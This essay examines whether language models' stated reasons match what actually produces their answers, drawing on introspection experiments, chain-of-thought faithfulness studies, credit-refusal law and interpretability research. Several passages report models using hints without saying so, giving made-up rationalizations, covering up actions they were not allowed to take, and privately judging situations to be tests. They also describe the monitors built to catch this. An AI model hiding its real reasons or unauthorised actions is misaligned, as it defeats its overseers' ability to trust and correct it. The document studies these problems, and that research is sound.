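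At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that there were no false alarms in a hundred trials without an injection, so the models were not simply saying yes to everything. Lindsey warns that the details the models added, such as that the thought felt "overly intense", may be invented.

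In another experiment, which comes closer to reasons, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity just before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its own intention therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, and an experimenter could change that activity to make it claim an intention it had never had.

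Researchers disagree about how much such results show. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* raises the possibility that models only notice that something is unusual, since they cannot reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to their input. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the injection before asking about it and kept the visible text the same, and the replies still carried information about which concept had been injected. But it does not claim that the model represents its own states. The replies may carry this information simply because the injected pattern persists and later processing uses it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to introspection. It found that before models answer, they process information about the injected state and regulate whether to express it.

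In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a model failed to report a state that clearly affected it. The researchers injected a pattern associated with pain, which changed the model's behaviour and could still be read from its activity at the point where it formed its answer. They could train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, none of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than the control conditions did, except in one case where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

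Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses, and Song and colleagues made a similar comparison for models in 2025. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities each model assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems right.

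Reliable access to its internal states would still not be enough for a model to report its reasons, because it would also have to detect that one state influenced another. The students who named Tide could recall both the word pair and their answer, but they didn't notice that the pair had influenced the answer. Most of the injection experiments test only whether a model can detect that a state is present.

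### When a false account disqualifies a reason

A language model can say that it worked out a sum by carrying the 1 when carrying played no part in its answer. It can still cite, defend and withdraw that explanation fluently, as the reason-giving reading requires. Whether the model belongs to the practice of giving reasons at all is a separate dispute. One false account cannot settle it, because the people who chose the stockings also gave false accounts and still belong to that practice. A false account does count against the narrower claim that the consideration the model cites was its reason for this particular answer.

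One way to check whether a model relied on the reason it states is to undermine that reason and see whether the answer changes. If a user tells the model that the cosine is 0.755, not 0.8, a model that relied on the cosine should stop answering 4. If it accepts the correction but reaches 4 another way, the cosine was a rationalization. A model whose reasoning was nudged by a hint can still pass this test, because it may give up its answer once someone refutes the considerations it cited.

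The result can also change over time. Suppose the model made up the cosine to fit the user's answer, but the written cosine then becomes part of its input and the model relies on it in later steps. Undermining the cosine would now change those steps, so it is a reason for them, though it was not a reason for the 4 that the model started from. Lehrer's lawyer believed in his client because of the cards and found the sound argument later. He is in a similar position if he comes to rely on the argument.

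The test doesn't work for the sum of 36 and 59, because the schoolbook method is correct and there is nothing to undermine. The only evidence in that case comes from inside the model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to collect it, which is to put the model's internal computation into words at each step of its writing and train a classifier to detect where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful. This method is close to the second system that Guarini imagined for his moral classifier, and it could be wrong in the same way.

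People do not reliably pass these tests. The students who blamed the teacher's accent for their dislike would fail if they went on disliking him once his accent had stopped bothering them. But the studies of people and of models can't be used to compare failure rates, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people would not notice, while the hint studies used a sentence that gives the answer outright. A shopper who overlooks the position of the stockings is sincerely mistaken, whereas a student who copied an answer from a stolen key and then presented an argument of his own would be lying or deceiving himself.

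A model that uses a hint without saying so is not necessarily lying, even though using the hint leaves traces inside it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that probes applied before a model has written a word can predict whether it will use a hint as accurately as a monitor that reads the whole chain of thought. But a network can encode a fact about itself without using it, and the students who remembered "ocean" and "moon" also had the relevant information without seeing its effect on them.

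A reason that played no part in the model's diagnosis can still be a good reason for the doctor to accept it. If the model cites a line on the X-ray that marks the edge of a collapsed lung, she can look for the line herself. If it is there, it is evidence of a collapsed lung whether or not the model used it. But if the model relied on the chest drain instead, the line gives her no grounds to expect a correct diagnosis for a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain.

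## What an explanation by reasons adds to a causal one

A doctor deciding whether to believe a model's diagnosis needs to know what counts in favour of it, while an engineer fixing the model needs to know what produced it. The difference is easy to see in a network small enough to explain completely in both ways.

### Two reports on one echo

Imagine a sonar network that receives three numbers: s for how slowly the echo dies away, r for how much the recorder reverberates, and b for how widely the frequencies spread. It has two hidden units:

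h₁ = ReLU(s − r)

h₂ = b

score = 2h₁ − h₂

The network outputs "metal" if the score is above 0 and "rock" otherwise. For an echo with s = 0.9, r = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the hidden activations are 0.8 and 0.5, so the score is 1.1 and the output is "metal".

A causal explanation of this answer is that h₁ raised the score by 1.6 and h₂ lowered it by 0.5. Setting h₁ to zero changes the answer to "rock", while setting h₂ to zero leaves the answer unchanged.

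A report by reasons would say that the echo died away slowly, which is strong evidence of metal because the recorder added little reverberation, and that the frequencies spread fairly widely, which is weaker evidence of rock. To quantify this evidence, the writer needs facts about echoes. Suppose such a slow decay is six times as likely from metal as from rock, and such a wide spread is twice as likely from rock as from metal. If metal and rock are equally common and the two signs are independent given the material, the odds of metal are 6 to 2, a probability of 75 percent.

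Nobody could work out the 75 percent from the causal report. The report would still be correct even if unusual training echoes had produced weights that give slow decay far more influence than it deserves.

Someone who knows the weights can predict the network's answer to any input. With r = 0.8, for example, h₁ drops to 0.1, the score is −0.3 and the answer is "rock". A reader of the reasons report would probably predict the same, since heavy reverberation undercuts the evidence of slow decay. That prediction would be right only because this network's weights happen to fit the way the evidence should be weighed. In a network with billions of weights, where nobody can do the arithmetic by hand, a short list of reasons might be more practical for predicting answers in ordinary cases. It would fail in a case like the overflow, where the answer doesn't depend on the evidence.

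An engineer who wants to reduce the influence of slow decay has to know that it works through h₁. But to tell whether that influence is too great, she has to compare it with how good slow decay is as evidence. A colleague who doubts the answer can object to the reasons report by pointing out that some rocks ring just as long, or that the recorder was faulty that day. He can't object to an activation of 0.8 in the same way, because it isn't offered as support for anything.

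To decide whether to trust the network, a user needs both the causal explanation, which shows that the network used a feature, and the explanation by reasons, which shows that the feature is good evidence.

Reasons also sometimes leave an answer unexplained. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses systems meant to respond to people's moral reasons, and points out that reasons weighed against each other may not favour any single option. Evidence can be balanced too, as in Pollock's windowless room. A network that uses a cut-off still gives an answer in that case, and only the causal report explains which answer it gives.

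### The charge of a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than they apply to each other. A judge who refuses bail may explain that the defendant is likely to flee, and nobody asks what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues thought explanations of a machine's decisions should likewise cite considerations and leave out the inner workings. On this view, the reasons report on the echo would normally be enough.

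One reply is that stating reasons is part of a shared practice in which people are held to the reasons they give. Stated reasons are often wrong as reports of causes, as Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers showed, but they are useful partly because of this practice. A loan officer who turns someone down for making too many recent applications for credit can expect a complaint if she approves a similar applicant the next day. If the applications turn out to belong to someone else with the same name, her manager will expect her to reconsider. Her stated reason constrains her later decisions, whatever went on in her brain. A list of considerations attached to a network's answer doesn't constrain anything unless someone arranges for it to.

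Zerilli's side can answer that an institution can make the arrangement. A bank, for example, could promise to stand by the reasons it gives for its network's decisions. But it can do so responsibly only if it knows that those reasons are connected with what the network does. Kozlovski discusses a case from Baum and colleagues in which an executive with the final say on hiring rejects an applicant named April because an accredited computer system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but the executive has no access to its reasoning and justifiably believes that it is sound. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not accountable for the discrimination. He also can't give April any explanation beyond the recommendation. To offer her a reason he could defend, he would need to know why the system recommended rejecting her, or rely on somebody who had checked.

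There is also a practical argument for demanding more of machines, because their decisions can be tested more thoroughly than people's. A bank can run an application through its network a thousand times with small changes, which nobody can do with a judge. One network may also handle every application the bank receives, so a fault in it can do more harm than one officer's prejudice. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have likewise defended a double standard for some kinds of situation. It seems most reasonable to allow that the same kind of explanation can be required for human and machine decisions, but to check the explanations of mach decisions more strictly.

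### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not sufficient under the regulation's text, as quoted on a bankers' forum in *Reg B adverse action*.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the regulation, explains in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, what the reasons must relate to. If a person makes the decision, they must relate to the facts in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed, and if a scoring system makes it, to the factors the system actually scored. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment, even if the system used the same facts. This is close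 to the single standard that Zerilli and colleagues wanted, since a lender doesn't have to report an officer's brain processes or a system's activations.

For a scoring system, however, these "reasons" are causes. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly. A lender whose network relied on a shortcut feature could therefore comply by naming that feature. The applicant could correct the record if the lender had the wrong car, but she would find it hard to dispute the relevance of the car's age without knowing what the lender took it to show.

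These duties are still in force, but in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including two circulars on them. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular on the proper use of the bureau's sample forms. The bureau cited a general policy against issuing guidance and did not question the documents' content, according to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports a new circular on complex algorithms in May 2026, but the description matches the 2022 circular so closely that this may be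 a mistake.

The bureau also amended Regulation B itself, effective July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists no change to the duty to give reasons, and the commentary still contained that duty in August. But the amendments removed the "effects test", under which a policy that looked neutral could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group. An applicant can still find out which factor counted against her, but she has lost one of the legal grounds for objecting to it.

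### One refusal with two main reasons

Even a lender that wants to name the main reason for a refusal may find that there is more than one correct answer. Suppose it scores applicants by the formula

score = −3 × credit used + 1 × years of history − 2 × recent enquiries

where "credit used" is the share of her credit limit that the applicant has already borrowed, and an enquiry is a check that another lender made when she applied for credit. The pass mark is −1.5. An applicant has used 0.9 of her limit and has 2 years of history and 3 recent enquiries, so her score is −2.7 + 2 − 6 = −6.7, and the lender refuses her.

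The usual way to find out how much each factor contributed is to compare her with someone else. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender may compare her score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose that the average applicant has used 0.3 of the limit and has 5 years of history and 1 enquiry, while the average for those who only just passed is 0.1, 3 and 2. Compared with all applicants, her credit use contributes −3 × (0.9 − 0.3) = −1.8. The other contributions follow in the same way:

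| Factor | Applicant | Contribution compared with all applicants | Contribution compared with those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit used | 0.9 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Years of history | 2 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Recent enquiries | 3 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | | −8.8 | −5.4 |

The main reason for the refusal is enquiries in one comparison and credit used in the other. Both comparisons use the same formula, applicant and decision, and in both the contributions add up exactly to the gap between her score and the group's average. The results differ because one comparison explains why she scored lower than a typical applicant, and the other why she scored lower than someone who only just passed. Compared with an imaginary applicant who has zero for everything, her two years of history would even count in her favour, by +2.

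Contributions like these are called attribution scores. Common methods for computing them in neural networks, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, also depend on a choice of baseline. This isn't a defect in itself, because how strongly enquiries count as evidence that someone won't repay also depends on how common they are among other borrowers. But it is a mistake to report the scores as *the* reasons for a decision without stating the baseline they were compared against.

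The main reason for a refusal is not necessarily what the applicant should change. If a letter gave her credit use as the main reason and she paid off everything she owed, her score would rise only to −4, and the lender would refuse her again. With no recent enquiries, her score would be −0.7, and she would pass.

Networks with hidden units add a further problem, because one factor's effect may depend on another. For example, a network might refuse people only if they have both high credit use and many enquiries. Removing either factor reverses a refusal, so each seems to be responsible for all of it. Shapley values avoid counting the refusal twice by averaging each factor's effect over the orders in which the factors could be introduced. The refusal occurs only when the second factor is introduced, and each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each is assigned half of the refusal.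 An applicant who read this would naturally think that she had two separate faults, although neither factor alone would have led to a refusal.

A large attribution score also does not show that a factor is good evidence. The −4 for enquiries is the weight of −2 multiplied by the difference of 2, and it would be the same if the weight came from a quirk in the training data. To find out whether people with many enquiries repay less often, the lender has to look at repayment records.

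### The European ruling

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what people can demand to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her credit automatically. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. The EU's data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

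According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it would not be a concise or intelligible explanation. The company might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

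This goes further than the US rule, which doesn't require a lender to say how a factor counted. In the scoring example, the applicant would learn that paying off her debts wouldn't have helped and that having no enquiries would. But this is still causal information about what would have changed the decision. She could use it to find a mistake or improve her chances, but a lender can provide it without showing that enquiries help predict whether people repay.

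She may not see all of it. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much to disclose. National law can't make a general rule denying access to trade secrets. The ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue, though the Austrian court has to settle the dispute itself.

### Explanations that have to agree with one another

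Suppose a lender refuses two people with identical credit records. One department compares the first with the average applicant, and its letter gives the number of credit enquiries as the main reason. Another department compares the second with applicants who were barely approved, and its letter gives the amount of credit used. Both letters are accurate, but anyone who sees both will wonder whether the lender has a consistent policy.

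Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, argues that people who use AI systems, rather than build them, need protection against this kind of failure. He calls what they need systematicity, an old ideal that a body of thought should be explicit, consistent and comprehensive, that its parts should support one another, and that its particular judgements should follow from general principles, preferably few. A language model can attach an explanation to every answer and still fall far short of this ideal, for example by producing a new principle whenever a user rejects the last one.

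Queloz's argument starts from what systematic thought does for people. Like Brandom, he thinks we understand a claim partly by seeing what follows from it. We also often decide whether to accept a claim by checking whether it fits with what we already accept. Working out the principles behind our judgements also reveals conflicts between them. Judges have to show how their decisions follow from general principles, partly so that people can check whether a court has treated like cases alike. An isolated explanation is little help with any of this. Queloz therefore regards the demand for interpretable and explainable AI as largely part of a broader demand for systematic AI.

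How systematic a model has to be depends on what people use it for. A model that summarises documents only has to be faithful to them, but researchers in fundamental physics may want a model to trace its results back to first principles. Queloz adds that insisting on a derivation for everything would make a model useless for most conversation.

Because reasons apply systematically across cases, outsiders can test stated reasons without looking inside the network. If a lender's stated principles imply that an applicant should pass, but the network rejects her, the network does not follow those principles. An explanation of only one answer is much harder to disprove.

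Explanations can agree with one another and still misdescribe the network. Queloz accepts that a justification made up afterwards may be enough for someone who mainly wants to know whether to act on an answer. A lender's network might decide applications by postcode, in a city where postcode closely matches income, while the lender explains every refusal by the applicant's low income. These explanations are consistent and rest on one simple principle. In Quine's terms, that principle fits nearly all the network's decisions but does not guide them. The lender could discover this by changing the postcode on an application and leaving the income alone.

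Queloz could reply that deciding by postcode conflicts with other principles people hold, such as fairness between neighbourhoods, and that a demand for systematicity would expose the conflict. But it would expose the conflict only once somebody had found out that the network used the postcode. Until then, the demand would apply to the lender's income-based explanation.

### What present tools can supply

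Researchers are giving up some of their hope for a complete causal account of large language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. That has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

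Anthropic made the change partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out steps. The company also has to investigate unwanted behaviour, including models' attempts to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. Asking about either is closer to asking for a motivating reason than to asking how the whole network works.

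Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can now be understood, even in models with trillions of parameters. He attributes the hard-to-interpret units of an early image network to flaws in its design, and reports that after ordinary improvements 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If this holds up, causal explanations will become much easier to read, but labelling a unit "recent enquiries" would still not show whether enquiries are a good reason to refuse a loan.

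Anthropic has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text, and now runs some monitors based on such tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their version to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the tool's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

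If such a description includes "this is probably a test" just before a model refuses a harmful request, an investigator gets a possible reason for the refusal in plain words, without having to guess it beforehand. She still has to intervene to check that the model used it, and to judge for herself whether being tested is a good reason to refuse.

Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A false detail from a monitor does limited harm if someone investigates the alarm before acting on it. A lender that copied the same kind of detail into a refusal letter could name a factor that its system never scored, which the US rules forbid.
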